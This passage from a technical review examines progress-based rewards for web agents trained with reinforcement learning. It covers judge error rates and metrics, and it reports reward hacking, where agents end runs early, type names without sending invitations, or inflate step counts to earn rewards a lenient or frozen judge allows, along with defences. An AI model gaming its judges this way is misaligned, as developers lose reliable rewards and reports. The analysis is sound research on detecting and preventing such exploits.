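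BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, is designed to keep later failures from distorting the evaluation of earlier actions more directly. It splits each run at its milestones, rewards partial progress within each segment, and estimates advantages at two scales. In the awesome-llms run, the failure at step 10 would then have less effect on the evaluation of the segment in which the agent created the project.

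The table also shows a mismatch in MiRA's formula. The value critic predicts the chance of success without discounting, but the return discounts a success five steps later to 0.59. The full-run estimate is therefore slightly negative with the outcome reward, even though the run succeeded. The mismatch doesn't affect how actions in the same state compare, because the trainer subtracts the same $V(s_t)$ for each of them.

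Wang and colleagues argue that training the value critic on success alone keeps the agent aligned with the true task. This does help, because with a good value critic a premature exit has an advantage of about −0.9, which is far too negative for any progress reward to offset. However, the shaped reward enters both estimates, and the agent learns from their average, so a value critic that ignores progress can't remove the progress reward from the advantage.

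MiRA's value critic never learns to predict the progress reward, so the agent keeps getting it in full, even for something it already does reliably. If the critic were trained on the shaped reward, it would learn to predict the 0.075 for creating the project, and an agent that always creates the project would get no further advantage from doing so.

Mixing the two estimates seems to matter early in training. When Wang and colleagues used only the one-step estimate, the success rate fell from about 31% to about 25% in the early phases, then recovered to over 37% by the sixth and final phase. They attribute the fall to a value critic that was still inaccurate, which is plausible because the one-step estimate passes the critic's errors straight to the agent. They didn't test the full-run estimate alone, so we don't know how much the one-step estimate contributes.

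### How much weight progress should get

Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by training with several values and comparing success rates. The table shows their results and the incentives for a run that fails after completing three of four subgoals. Suppose an agent can either accept this failure or make an attempt that will either succeed or end with no progress. The break-even chance is the chance of success below which accepting the failure gives the higher expected reward, ignoring discounting.

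| $\alpha$ | Reward for success | Reward for the failed run | Break-even chance | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.075 | 7% | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.225 | 17% | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 25% | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 33% | 25.5% |

A weight of 0.1 made almost no difference, 0.3 helped, and both larger weights did worse than no progress reward at all. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak signal is too small to stand out from the noise, while a strong one makes the agent pursue subgoals at the expense of the task. The rising break-even chance fits this explanation, but a larger $\alpha$ also multiplies every error in the critic's scores, which could slow learning even if the best policy stayed the same. If agents trained with a weight of 0.8 complete more subgoals but succeed less often, that would support Wang and colleagues'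 explanation. If they complete fewer subgoals and also succeed less often, errors in the critic's scores are the more likely cause.

The evidence for 0.3 is also weaker than it looks in the table. The five percentages correspond to 51, 52, 60, 47 and 42 successes out of 165, the number of tasks in WebArena-Lite. If each figure comes from one attempt at each task, the gain of nine tasks at 0.3 could easily be chance. The drop of 18 tasks between 0.3 and 0.8 is less likely to be. Wang and colleagues describe the tasks as a held-out validation set, but because the percentages fit the size of WebArena-Lite, they may have selected $\alpha$ on the same tasks they used for their final results.

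The best weight probably also depends on the quality of the critic and the length of the tasks, so 0.3 may not be best in other setups. The useful range can be narrow. In the sweep, a weight of 0.3 improved performance, but 0.5 reduced it.

### ProgRM's longer window

*ProgRM* also pays for changes in predicted progress, but it lets the developer choose how far back the comparison reaches:

$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-k},$$

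where $P_t$ is the score at step $t$. With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary change from one step to the next. With $k = 3$, the agent receives each increase up to three times. Creating the project at step 5 would add 0.25 to the rewards at steps 5, 6 and 7, so opening the members page and inviting primer would get credit for creating the project. An increase near the end of the run pays less often. The last subgoal, completed at step 9 of a ten-step run, would pay only twice, although it is the one that completes the task.

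Agents trained with $k = 1$ solved 62% of 150 phone tasks, and agents trained with $k = 3$ solved 54%, slightly below the 56% achieved after imitation training alone. *ProgRM* suggests that a longer window could help when single actions achieve very little, for example in very long runs, but that ordinary phone tasks aren't like this. With one result for each setting, the 12-task gap between the two settings isn't conclusive. There is still little reason to choose the longer window, because it blurs the information that a reward for each step is supposed to provide.

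ProgRM's reward, as described, consists of progress alone, so it has no equivalent of $\alpha$. A failure at 0.75 progress earns three-quarters as much as a success. In the earlier example, the agent should therefore prefer the certain failure unless copying works more than 75% of the time. ProgRM's agents still did slightly better than agents trained on predicted outcomes, and the clearest drop was in failures caused by useless repetition. This suggests that agents rarely had to choose between a safe partial result and a risky complete one on these tasks. Such choices may be more common on tasks with several very different routes.

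### StainFlow's two weights

Hao and colleagues add progress to the advantage directly. For step $t$ of a run with outcome $R$, they use

$$A_t = \frac{R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \eta\,\frac{\hat r_t - \mu_P}{\sigma_P},$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Here $\hat r_t$ is the step's progress reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations over a group of runs on the same task. The weight $\eta$ plays a similar role to $\alpha$, but it applies to rewards that have already been rescaled, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

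If half the runs in a group succeed, the outcome part of the advantage is +1 for successes and −1 for failures. With $\eta = 0.5$, a step in a failed run needs a progress reward more than two standard deviations above average to get a positive advantage. If all the runs fail, the outcome part is zero and progress alone determines which actions become more likely. The influence of progress can therefore vary between tasks with different success rates, even when $\eta$ is the same.

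Hao and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. As with MiRA, a moderate weight worked best. With a weight of 0.5, the agent solved 60.3% of 116 phone tasks.

StainFlow's progress reward is a score for each step rather than a change in score, so its terms don't cancel over a run. The weight $\lambda_r$ sets the share of the reward that depends on what is on screen rather than on verified key steps. At the default of 0.4, an agent that waits on a page showing everything relevant gets 0.4 at each step. This is close to the average reward for steps in failed runs (0.41) and far below the average in successful ones (0.78). The trainer subtracts the group's average, so it would give such waiting little or no credit. This provides some of the protection that MiRA gets from telescoping.

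That protection weakens as the reward for visible things grows. When Hao and colleagues raised $\lambda_r$ from 0.4 to 0.8, the average reward in failed runs rose from 0.41 to 0.61, and the number of tasks solved fell from 70 to 66. At 0.2, the agent solved 69. These differences are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if rewarding what is on screen guides the agent less well than rewarding what it has just achieved.

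## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

Every progress reward in MiRA begins with a yes or no from a prompted model, so a developer needs to know how often those answers are wrong. The direct way to find out is to have people answer the same questions. A ten-step run with four subgoals involves forty questions, but a person only has to record the first step at which each subgoal is complete, or "never", and any later step that undoes it.

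### Comparing the judge with people

In the failed awesome-llms run, the agent types the third name but never sends the invitation. Suppose the judge makes two mistakes about this run:

| Subgoal | Complete from (person) | Complete from (judge) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the new-project page | step 2 | step 2 | none |
| Enter the name, set visibility to public | step 4 | step 3 | one step early |
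| Finalise the project | step 5 | step 5 | none |
| Add the three members | never | step 9 | false completion |

Each combination of a step and a subgoal is one pair to compare. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of complete pairs that the judge marks complete, here 22 of 22. The false-positive rate is the share of incomplete pairs that it marks complete, here 3 of 18, or 17%. The judge marks the visibility subgoal complete one step early, a timing error of minus one step. The two mistakes produce three false positives because the false completion counts at both step 9 and step 10, so it helps to report separately how often the judge credits a subgoal that the agent never completed.

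The sample should resemble the runs that the training method labels. For MiRA, these are the runs that the outcome judge accepted, some of which will be failures. The results should also be broken down by subgoal and by site, since a good average can hide a subgoal that the judge nearly always gets wrong.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the judge's error rate. If the judge falsely credits a subgoal in 5 of 50 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. With 20 of 200, the range narrows to 7% to 15%. Labelling more runs helps more than labelling more steps of the same runs, because neighbouring steps show similar pages and the judge tends to make the same mistake on them.

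People also disagree with each other. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled runs by web agents as successful or not. When two people labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time. Agreement about subgoals could be lower when the wording is vague, so disagreements between labellers are also an easy way to find subgoals that need rewriting.

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) trains language models on mathematics and tool use, with GPT-5-mini scoring each subgoal from 0 to 3 using a rubric for the skill involved. Jiang and Ferraro checked 100 of these scores by hand, sampled evenly across the four levels, and found no systematic disagreement. This is reassuring, but they give no error rates. Even if all of the roughly 25 scores checked at one level were right, the judge could still be wrong 10% of the time at that level.

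The judge also scored 20 fixed subgoals of each task type five times during training, and only two of the scores changed. This tests consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge that made the same mistake every time, such as counting typed names as added members, would still pass.

### Rare subgoals have less reliable ticks

Suppose the judge detects 90% of completed subgoals and wrongly ticks 10% of incomplete ones. If a subgoal is complete in 20% of the checked steps, then 1,000 checks include 200 complete cases and 800 incomplete ones. The judge ticks 180 of the complete cases and 80 of the incomplete ones. Its precision, the share of its ticks that are correct, is therefore 180 out of 260, or 69%.

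The same error rates give very different precision for the four subgoals of the successful awesome-llms run:

| Subgoal | Steps at which it is complete | Precision of a tick |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the new-project page | 9 of 10 | 99% |
| Enter the name, set visibility to public | 7 of 10 | 95% |
| Finalise the project | 6 of 10 | 93% |
| Add the three members | 2 of 10 | 69% |

The judge's ticks for the last subgoal are the least reliable, although that subgoal is the closest to success. Precision falls further if the sample also includes failed runs, in which the agent never adds all three members. With a success rate of 31%, the last subgoal is complete in about 6% of checked steps, and only 37% of its ticks are correct.

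Accuracy alone can hide such problems. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OGRBench, a collection of 1,409 recorded runs on phones, computers and websites, about half of them successful. With one set of prompts, GPT-5-mini rejected every run, yet it scored 79.2% accuracy on the macOS runs because most of those had failed. A result this extreme may come from the prompt or from the way the software read the answers.

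A high detection rate is not enough on its own either. Lù and colleagues also asked their judges whether an agent had done anything unnecessary that could cause side effects. GPT-4o mini caught 71% of the runs where this had happened, but only 7% of the runs it flagged were real cases.

### When a tick is permanent

MiRA works with a cumulative count, which suggests that a subgoal stays complete once the judge has ticked it. The judge then has a new chance to make a lasting mistake at every step. If it wrongly ticks an incomplete subgoal 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false tick in ten steps is

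$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

In the failed awesome-llms run, the agent never adds all three members in its ten steps, so it would have a 40% chance of wrongly getting credit for adding them all. Over 30 steps, the chance would be 79%.

Missed completions are much less serious than false positives when ticks are permanent, because the judge can correct a miss at the next step but can never remove a false tick. In the successful run, the judge has two chances to notice that the agent has added the third member. With a detection rate of 90%, it misses both 1% of the time, so most false negatives only cause a short delay.

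The 40% figure is close to a worst case. If the judge misreads a page the same way every time, ten checks of that page are hardly more likely to produce a false completion than one. The true rate per run for a given judge is probably between 5% and 40%, which is another reason to count false completions per run as well as per step.

Whole-run judges face the same problem, and OGRBench gives a rough estimate of its size. Li and colleagues tested two simple schemes. One asks the judge about each state in turn and accepts the run as soon as any state passes. The other shows the judge only the final two screenshots. For five versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, the reported precision and recall imply false-positive rates of 34% to 56% under the first scheme and 9% to 21% under the second. The schemes also gave the judge different amounts of evidence, so repeated chances to pass may not explain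 the whole gap. For Gemini 3 Flash, the two rates were almost equal, at about 8% and 7%, so a strong judge may avoid most of the extra false positives.

A simple precaution is to require two yes answers in a row. This cuts the chance of a false tick over ten steps from 40% to about 2% if errors are independent. But it makes late completions harder to confirm. The judge would have to say yes at both step 9 and step 10 to credit the third member, which reduces the detection rate for that subgoal from 99% to 81%. Requiring two answers also doesn't help when a misreading lasts for several steps.

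### How MiRA's subgoals were validated

Wang and colleagues did not compare the subgoal judge with human labels. The 40 examples they labelled by hand tested their failure analyser, which is a separate tool. For the subgoals, they looked at whether the judge's ticks predict final success:

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | Chance that a random successful run has more subgoals ticked than a random failed one, counting ties as half |
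| Kendall's τ | 0.46 | Rank correlation between the number of ticks and success |
| Precision of "all ticked" | 0.79 | Share of runs with every subgoal ticked that succeeded |
| Recall of "all ticked" | 0.60 | Share of successful runs with every subgoal ticked |
| F1 of "all ticked" | 0.68 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so 0.84 is good. The chance of success also rose with every additional subgoal. The τ of 0.46 is lower, but ties can keep τ below 1 even when the ranking is perfect. There are many ties here because success is a yes/no outcome and the number of ticks takes only a few values.

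The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but the unrounded precision and recall match 38 of 48 and 38 of 63 exactly. If those are the actual counts, the judge ticked every subgoal in ten failed runs and left at least one unticked in 25 successful runs. With samples this size, the precision could plausibly lie between 66% and 88%, and the recall between 48% and 71%.

These results depend on both the subgoals and the judge. If a run failed with every subgoal ticked, the judge may have given a false positive, or the four subgoals may have left out something the task required. The first problem calls for a better judge and the second for better subgoals. Someone would have to look at the ten runs to tell which happened.

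The validation also ignores timing. It uses one set of ticks per run, with no record of when the judge gave them. Suppose that at step 1 of each run, a judge ticked every subgoal the agent would later complete. Its AUROC would match that of a judge with perfect timing, but its progress labels would be useless. This is probably the most important gap, since the reward depends on which step raises the score.

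The runs came from an agent already trained with MiRA, so the judge's ticks had influenced its behaviour. The subgoals would look more predictive if the agent had learned to succeed by following them, and less predictive if it had learned to collect ticks without finishing the task. Either way, the figures may not apply to the agents whose runs the critic first learned from, which had trained without subgoals.

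The reported figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues used the same validation to choose the subgoal prompt. They report no simple baseline, such as run length, which might predict failure fairly well on its own because agents that get stuck tend to produce long runs.

The MiRA paper contrasts its milestones with learned process rewards, which it describes as noisy and unverifiable, and says that explicit milestones have "the verifiable reliability of ground-truth objectives." This seems too strong. A person can verify the milestones, but MiRA uses a prompted model to do so, and nobody has published that model's error rate.

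### Evidence from judges of whole runs

There is much more evidence about judges that decide whether a whole run succeeded than about judges of subgoals. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks and compared twelve judges with experts' labels. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. It detected 83.1% of the successful runs. Newer models are likely to do better.

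Showing the judge the final page improved its precision only slightly. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% when it saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, 64.5% when it also saw a screenshot, and 62.1% when it also saw both a screenshot and the page text. The judge may have relied mostly on the agent's own account of what it had done. If a judge of subgoals does the same, it could mark "add three members" as complete because the agent wrote that it had added them.

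Hand-written rules made the opposite mistake of rejecting successful runs. The benchmarks' checks had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. Any study that treats such rules as the truth may therefore count some successes as failures. For example, some of MiRA's ten apparent failures with every subgoal marked complete may have been successes that the benchmark rejected.

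OGRBench also takes its labels from benchmark rules, so some of the false positives it records may be real successes. It is still useful for comparing methods on the same runs. Hao and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with four schemes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

| What the judge does | Accuracy | Detection rate | Precision | False-positive rate | Precision if 20% of runs succeed |
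|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the last two screenshots | 69.4% | 50.4% | 80.7% | 12% | 51% |
| Sees as many screenshots as fit | 81.5% | 83.6% | 80.1% | 21% | 50% |
| Verifies and reviews milestones (OS-Themis) | 86.6% | 84.1% | 88.4% | 11% | 66% |
| Tracks entities (StainFlow) | 88.2% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 13% | 64% |

As with Qwen3.5-27B, seeing more screenshots raised the detection rate (here from 50% to 84%) at almost the same precision. The false-positive rate also rose, from 12% to 21%, so failed runs became nearly twice as likely to earn a reward. Precision held steady because the judge also accepted many more real successes, so a developer who compared only precision would miss the rise in false positives.

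The last column shows how much the balanced benchmark overstates the reliability of all four schemes. If only a fifth of an agent's runs succeeded, as might happen early in training, about half of the runs accepted under either of the simple schemes would be failures, compared with about a third under OS-Themis or StainFlow.

The judging scheme seems to affect accuracy at least as much as the model does. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, accuracy ranged from 67.1% to 87.4% across schemes. With StainFlow's scheme, it ranged only from 81.1% to 88.2% across five models. Li and colleagues attribute much of OS-Themis's precision to a reviewer role, which looks for requirements that no milestone covers and criteria that are too lenient, then sends the milestones back for another check.

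Published figures are a poor guide to how a new judge will perform, even when the descriptions match. Li and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash on OGRBench with the final two screenshots, and reported a detection rate of 63.0% and a precision of 89.8%, compared with 50.4% and 80.7% in the table. One paper calls the scheme ZeroGUI and the other calls it DigiRL. Differences in the prompt presumably explain the gap, so a developer has to test the judge with the exact prompt that will be used in training.

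None of these results gives the error rate for a single subgoal. Checking a subgoal, such as whether a project exists, should be easier than checking an entire task, so a judge may well be more accurate on subgoals. But a judge of whole runs gives only one verdict per run, while MiRA's judge answers four questions at every step and so has many more chances to be wrong.

### Errors that slow learning

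Random errors mostly weaken the reward. Suppose the judge has the same detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$ for every subgoal and page, and the progress label is the share of subgoals ticked, without permanent ticks. If the true share is $q$, the average label is

$$dq + f(1-q) = f + (d-f)\,q.$$

The constant $f$ cancels when the trainer subtracts one score from another, so every difference in progress is multiplied by $d - f$. With a detection rate $d$ of 90% and a false-positive rate $f$ of 10%, this factor is 0.8. Creating the project would then raise the average label by 0.2 instead of 0.25. With MiRA's shaping weight of 0.3, the agent would receive 0.06 instead of 0.075, as if the weight were 0.24. Better actions still score higher than worse ones on average as long as $d$ is greater than $f$. If the two are equal, the reward no longer distinguishes between them, and if $d$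 is smaller, the reward favors the worse actions.

The individual labels also become noisy. With the same error rates and four independent answers, the change in the label from one step to the next has a standard deviation of about 0.21, slightly more than the 0.2 that completing a subgoal adds on average. The progress critic removes much of this noise by averaging over similar steps, but this requires more labelled runs.

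The same reasoning applies to a judge of whole runs, and it gives an estimate of the cost. Suppose a trainer wants to detect that an action slightly raises the chance of success. If a share $p$ of runs succeed, the judge accepts a share $m = f + (d-f)p$ of them, and the number of runs needed grows by the factor

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{(d-f)^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the judge's verdicts. The denominator contains the variance of the true outcomes and the square of the factor by which the signal shrinks. The table compares a lenient judge with a strict one:

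| Judge | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Runs needed if 10% succeed | Runs needed if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1× | 1× |
| Lenient | 90% | 10% | 2.6× | 1.6× |
| Strict | 70% | 2% | 1.9× | 2.0× |

The lenient judge is better when half of the runs succeed, but the strict judge is better when success is rare, even though it misses three times as many successes. When success is rare, there are many more failures for the judge to accept by mistake. Li and colleagues argue that false positives are especially harmful in reinforcement learning, and that once the detection rate is high enough, it is worth detecting slightly fewer successes to gain precision. The calculation supports this for hard tasks and rare subgoals, but the best balance may shift as the agent improves.

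### Errors that misdirect it

Errors become more dangerous when they depend on what the agent does. Suppose the judge detects real completions of "add three members" 90% of the time, and its false-positive rate is usually 5% but rises to 60% when all three names are visible in the invitation box. Typing the last name then raises the average label by (0.60 − 0.05)/4, or about 0.14, while sending the invitation raises it by (0.90 − 0.60)/4, or 0.075. With MiRA's weight, the agent receives a reward of about 0.041 for typing the name and 0.023 for sending the invitation. More data won't help, because the critic learns this pattern more accurately the more often it occurs, and training can push the agent toward such errors.

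Systematic false negatives can also misdirect an agent. If the judge never recognises that a project became public through the settings page, the agent will learn to prefer the standard form. This is usually less harmful, since the agent still completes the task, but it could steer the agent away from a shorter or more reliable route.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the kind of error a judge makes matters a great deal. They trained web agents with three judges of whole runs: GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it, and Qwen3-VL-8B without such training. The imitation model agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new runs. The agents' average success rate on three benchmarks was 68.3% with the imitation model and 68.4% with GPT-4.1. Disagreement on a tenth of the runs therefore did no visible harm on average, although results on individual benchmarks differed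 by up to about five points in both directions.

With the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the agent earned a higher training reward than with the other judges, but its real success rate was substantially lower. Random errors could have slowed learning, but they would not explain the higher reward. More likely, the judge accepted certain kinds of failure and the agent learned to produce them. The 89.8% figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1's labels, not accuracy, so any mistakes that the judge trained to imitate GPT-4.1 learned from it count as correct answers.

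MiRA's outcome judge, a separate model that decides which runs count as successful, seems to have a similar problem. After training, the share of runs in which the agent stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the high reward for success, which encourages agents to stop before they are sure. They also blame the outcome judge, which tends to accept an answer without checking its details if the agent reached the right page.

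Such mistakes also affect the progress reward, because MiRA computes progress labels only for runs that the outcome judge accepts. If this judge were as precise as the best one in *AgentRewardBench*, three in ten of those runs would be failures. Their labels would still rise to 1, because the formula sets the final step of every accepted run to full progress, regardless of the subgoal judge's verdict on the last subgoal. Measuring only the subgoal judge would miss this source of error, so the human labels should also record whether each run succeeded.

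## Testing whether the agent can earn progress without doing the task

A judge that is accurate on a fixed sample of runs may still fail in training, because training changes the runs. Suppose a developer has 100 runs in which the agent never added the three members to awesome-llms. In five of them, the agent typed the names but stopped without sending the invitations, and the judge wrongly ticked the last subgoal in four of those five. It made the same mistake in only one of the other 95, so its false-positive rate is 5%. Training then makes the agent more likely to type the names and stop, because doing so earns reward. If half of the incomplete runs come to end this way, the same judge will wrongly tick the last subgoal in about 40% of incomplete runs. Random errors don't become more common in this way, because the agent can't learn to reproduce them.

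*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises two earlier results. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward unhackable only if raising it can never lower the true reward. MiRA's reward doesn't meet this standard, since failed runs keep the reward for the subgoals they completed. Pan and colleagues (2022) found that more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more effectively, and that true performance sometimes drops suddenly once capability passes a threshold. A judge that worked for a weak agent may therefore need retesting with a stronger one.

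Early success is also weak evidence that a reward is sound. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes work in which true performance under a flawed reward first improves and then declines. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's own narration can sway judges, and that judges of similar accuracy can differ in how easily they are swayed.

### Errors of the judge and errors of the critic

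In MiRA, the critic supplies the progress reward, and the subgoal judge affects it only through the labels. Either model can be wrong without the other, so a developer needs to compare both with a person's assessment of the same steps:

| What the agent did | Judge | Critic's score | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed the third name but sent nothing | Ticks the last subgoal | Rises | The judge, copied by the critic |
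| Scrolled up and down for ten steps | Ticks nothing | Rises | The critic |
| Opened a page listing usual collaborators | Ticks the last subgoal | Stays flat | The judge, with no effect on the reward so far |

If the judge counts a typed name as progress, it needs a stricter question or better evidence, and the critic then needs new labels. Testing only the judge would not reveal a critic that rewards scrolling. A better judge won't fix that problem unless the critic also trains on runs in which scrolling achieved nothing.

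The outcome judge is a third source of error, and its mistakes can add more unearned reward, because a false success earns an outcome reward of 1 while progress can add at most 0.3.

### Wrong endings after MiRA training

MiRA's agent wrongly ended 31% of its runs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the high reward for success and a lenient outcome judge. They saw the same tendency in all the agents they trained, so the progress reward can't be the only cause.

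This would count as hacking only if the agent were exploiting the judge's leniency. Even with a perfect outcome judge, a looping agent loses nothing by guessing, because continuing to loop earns nothing more and ending the run has some chance of success. More runs also reach an ending, as the share that got stuck midway fell from about 33% after imitation training to about 21% with MiRA.

A fairer measure is the share of endings that were wrong. If the failure figures are shares of all runs, MiRA's agent ended 74% of its runs itself (43% correctly and 31% wrongly), so about 42% of its endings were wrong. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had no such training, is a rough comparison. When Wang and colleagues gave it subgoals to plan with, its wrong endings rose from 9.5% to 12.0% of runs, but their share of all endings fell slightly, from 29% to 27%. Longer runs therefore don't necessarily lead to a higher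 share of wrong endings. But Gemini and Gemma are different models, so the comparison can't show that the outcome judge caused MiRA's higher share.

A better test would track how often the outcome judge accepts endings that the benchmark rejects. If this rate rises during training, the agent is probably learning what the judge overlooks. Wang and colleagues don't report this rate.

### The thumbs-down case

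*ProgRM* has a clearer example of a wrong action that earned reward. In some of its phone tasks, the agent must find an article and then bookmark, share or rate it. After reinforcement learning, some agents gave an article a thumbs-down when the task required a thumbs-up, and two of the three reward models sometimes gave these runs a high score.

| Reward model used in training | Tasks of this type solved, out of 51 | Failed runs it accepted |
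|---|---|---|
| None (imitation training only) | 43 | – |
| Trained on success or failure | 40 | 53% |
| Trained on automatic progress labels | 42 | 18% |
| Trained on the benchmark's milestones | 45 | 4% |

The counts and rates are calculated from the published percentages. The rates cover all 150 test tasks and appear to come from runs by the agent trained with each reward model, since the share of successful runs exactly matches that agent's success rate. These are the right runs to test because they will include any exploits the agent has learned. But there are no comparable rates from before training, so we can't tell how much of the 53% is due to the agent adapting to its reward model.

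The agents may also have confused two similar buttons, in which case the reward model failed to correct the mistake rather than caused it. The differences are only one to three tasks, but the order is what we would expect if false positives do harm. ProgRM uses no prompted judge, so its false positives are the same kind of error as the critic's. With the most accurate of the three models, 50% more training raised the success rate from 62% to 67%, so there was no sign yet of the decline that a flawed reward can cause.

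### Step and checklist rewards that models exploited

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems, with a 14-billion-parameter model judging its solutions. One of their rewards, for solutions in a valid format, was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps were judged correct and $y$ is 1 if the judge accepted the whole solution and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rejected solution has three correct steps and one wrong one. It earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. Splitting each correct step into three raises this to 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36 without any better mathematics. Merging everything into a single step earns 0.4 if the judge accepts that step.

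Rahman and colleagues found that some models inflated the number of steps and others reduced it. In one case, the training reward was at its highest while test accuracy was near zero. Their best model was trained on the judge's final verdict alone, with a rule that allowed only one answer and nothing after it. It averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, against 43.9% for a model trained on the true answers. A judge can therefore be a good source of reward if its score is hard to inflate. MiRA is safe from the particular exploit of changing the step count, because it fixes the number of subgoals before the run starts.

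Checklists can also fail by leaving something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with one verifier and evaluated them with a separate panel of three frontier judges. The models exploited criteria in three recurring ways, which a stronger verifier made less common but didn't eliminate. Even with the stronger verifier, judges that used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. An agent could likewise get better at MiRA's four subgoals but worse at the task if the subgoals omit something the task requires.

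Jiang and Ferraro warn, citing earlier work, that inconsistent judges can encourage hacking and destabilise training. They saw no collapse of the reward in their own runs, but hacking raises the reward, so this doesn't rule it out. Their test of different weights is more worrying. Training raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 89.1% to 95.8% when the judge's scores made up 30% of the reward, but lowered it to 82.7% when they made up 70%. Hacking would explain the drop, but so would a noisy reward, and they don't report how the judge scored that run.

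A frozen judge may be especially easy to exploit. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes problems, another solves them, and a third scores the results. When the scoring model stayed fixed, the problem writer learned to earn high scores that no longer reflected the quality of its problems. Retraining the scoring model along with the others greatly reduced this. MiRA takes its outcome judge from WebRL, and MiRA's published algorithm never updates that judge.

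The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, found no substantial reward hacking in a manual inspection of the rewards given to agents trained on graphical interfaces with language models as judges. It also tested an outcome judge on 300 human-labelled runs and concluded that the judge was useful despite its false positives, because a failed run that the judge accepts still contains many correct steps. The reward for those steps can outweigh the reward for the wrong ones.

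This argument works when the wrong steps vary from run to run. In the failed awesome-llms run, accepting the result would reinforce nine reasonable actions and one premature ending. If the judge keeps accepting the same premature ending, training reinforces it as reliably as the reasonable actions.

### How a false success can reinforce itself

MiRA trains in six phases, each using runs from the latest version of the agent. A single false success can affect later phases in several ways:

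1. The agent types "abishek" into the invitation box and ends the run. The outcome judge sees the members page and accepts the run.
2. The trainer gives the run an outcome reward of 1 and stores it with the successes, for possible reuse in later phases. The value critic learns that such pages lead to success.
3. The run now qualifies for progress labels, which end at 1.0 as in every accepted run.
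4. The progress critic learns to score similar endings near 1.0, and the agent earns progress reward for them.
5. MiRA selects new tasks that resemble its recorded failures. The false success isn't recorded as a failure, so it doesn't lead to more practice on this kind of task.

The critic can learn to score a false ending as full progress even if the outcome judge rarely accepts it. Suppose the judge accepts one in ten runs that end with the third invitation unsent. If the critic trains only on accepted runs, every example it sees of this ending is labeled 1.0. The other nine runs have no labels, so they can't correct the score. If they were included with a label of 0.75, the critic would learn an average of about 0.78. The value critic, which also trains on failures, would estimate only a 0.1 chance of success for this ending.

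The critic's mistake would then raise the progress reward from 0.225 to 0.3, ignoring discounting, for a run that the outcome judge correctly rejects. This increase is small, so the false outcome reward probably causes most of the harm.

Several parts of MiRA limit the loop. The agent also trains on new failed runs, so every correct rejection makes the false ending less likely. The trainer reuses old successes only if they are moderately predictable to the current agent, with a perplexity between about 1.1 and 2. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the agent gives each token, so old runs drop out once that mean exceeds about 0.9.

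The loop is most likely to develop on tasks the agent can't do. Suppose the outcome judge accepts 90% of attempts that properly send an invitation and 10% of attempts that never send it. An agent that can send the invitation should learn to do so, but for an agent that never manages to, a 10% chance of reward is the best available. This would make hacking most common on the hardest tasks, where extra reward is also most useful. The loop follows from the published procedure, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often it occurs.

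### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to judge what happened on the site rather than what the agent wrote about it. MiRA's agents add comments to their actions that describe the element they are using and cite information from the page. A developer can remove these comments before the judge reads the action history. The history may then show only that the agent clicked element 12, so the software has to add the element's label from the page itself.

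Screenshots may also omit the fact the judge needs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes verifier agents that can inspect the environment. For awesome-llms, such a verifier could open the member list and the project's settings. This takes extra browser actions for every run, and the verifier must not change anything. This method suits a final check much better than forty checks during a ten-step run. Hu and colleagues describe a less demanding approach called SmartSnap, which trains the agent to collect visual evidence of its own success. The judge then has less to read, but the agent chooses the evidence, so missing evidence has to count as a failure.

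Code can replace the judge for checking plain facts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sends every criterion that code can check to a fixed program and leaves only the rest to a language model. The program must check a value rather than a model's verdict. For the fourth subgoal, the model would extract the list of members, and the program would compare it with the three usernames. If the program only checked that the model answered "true" when asked whether all three are present, the model would still be making the judgment. The extraction can still be wrong if the model reads names from the invitation box.

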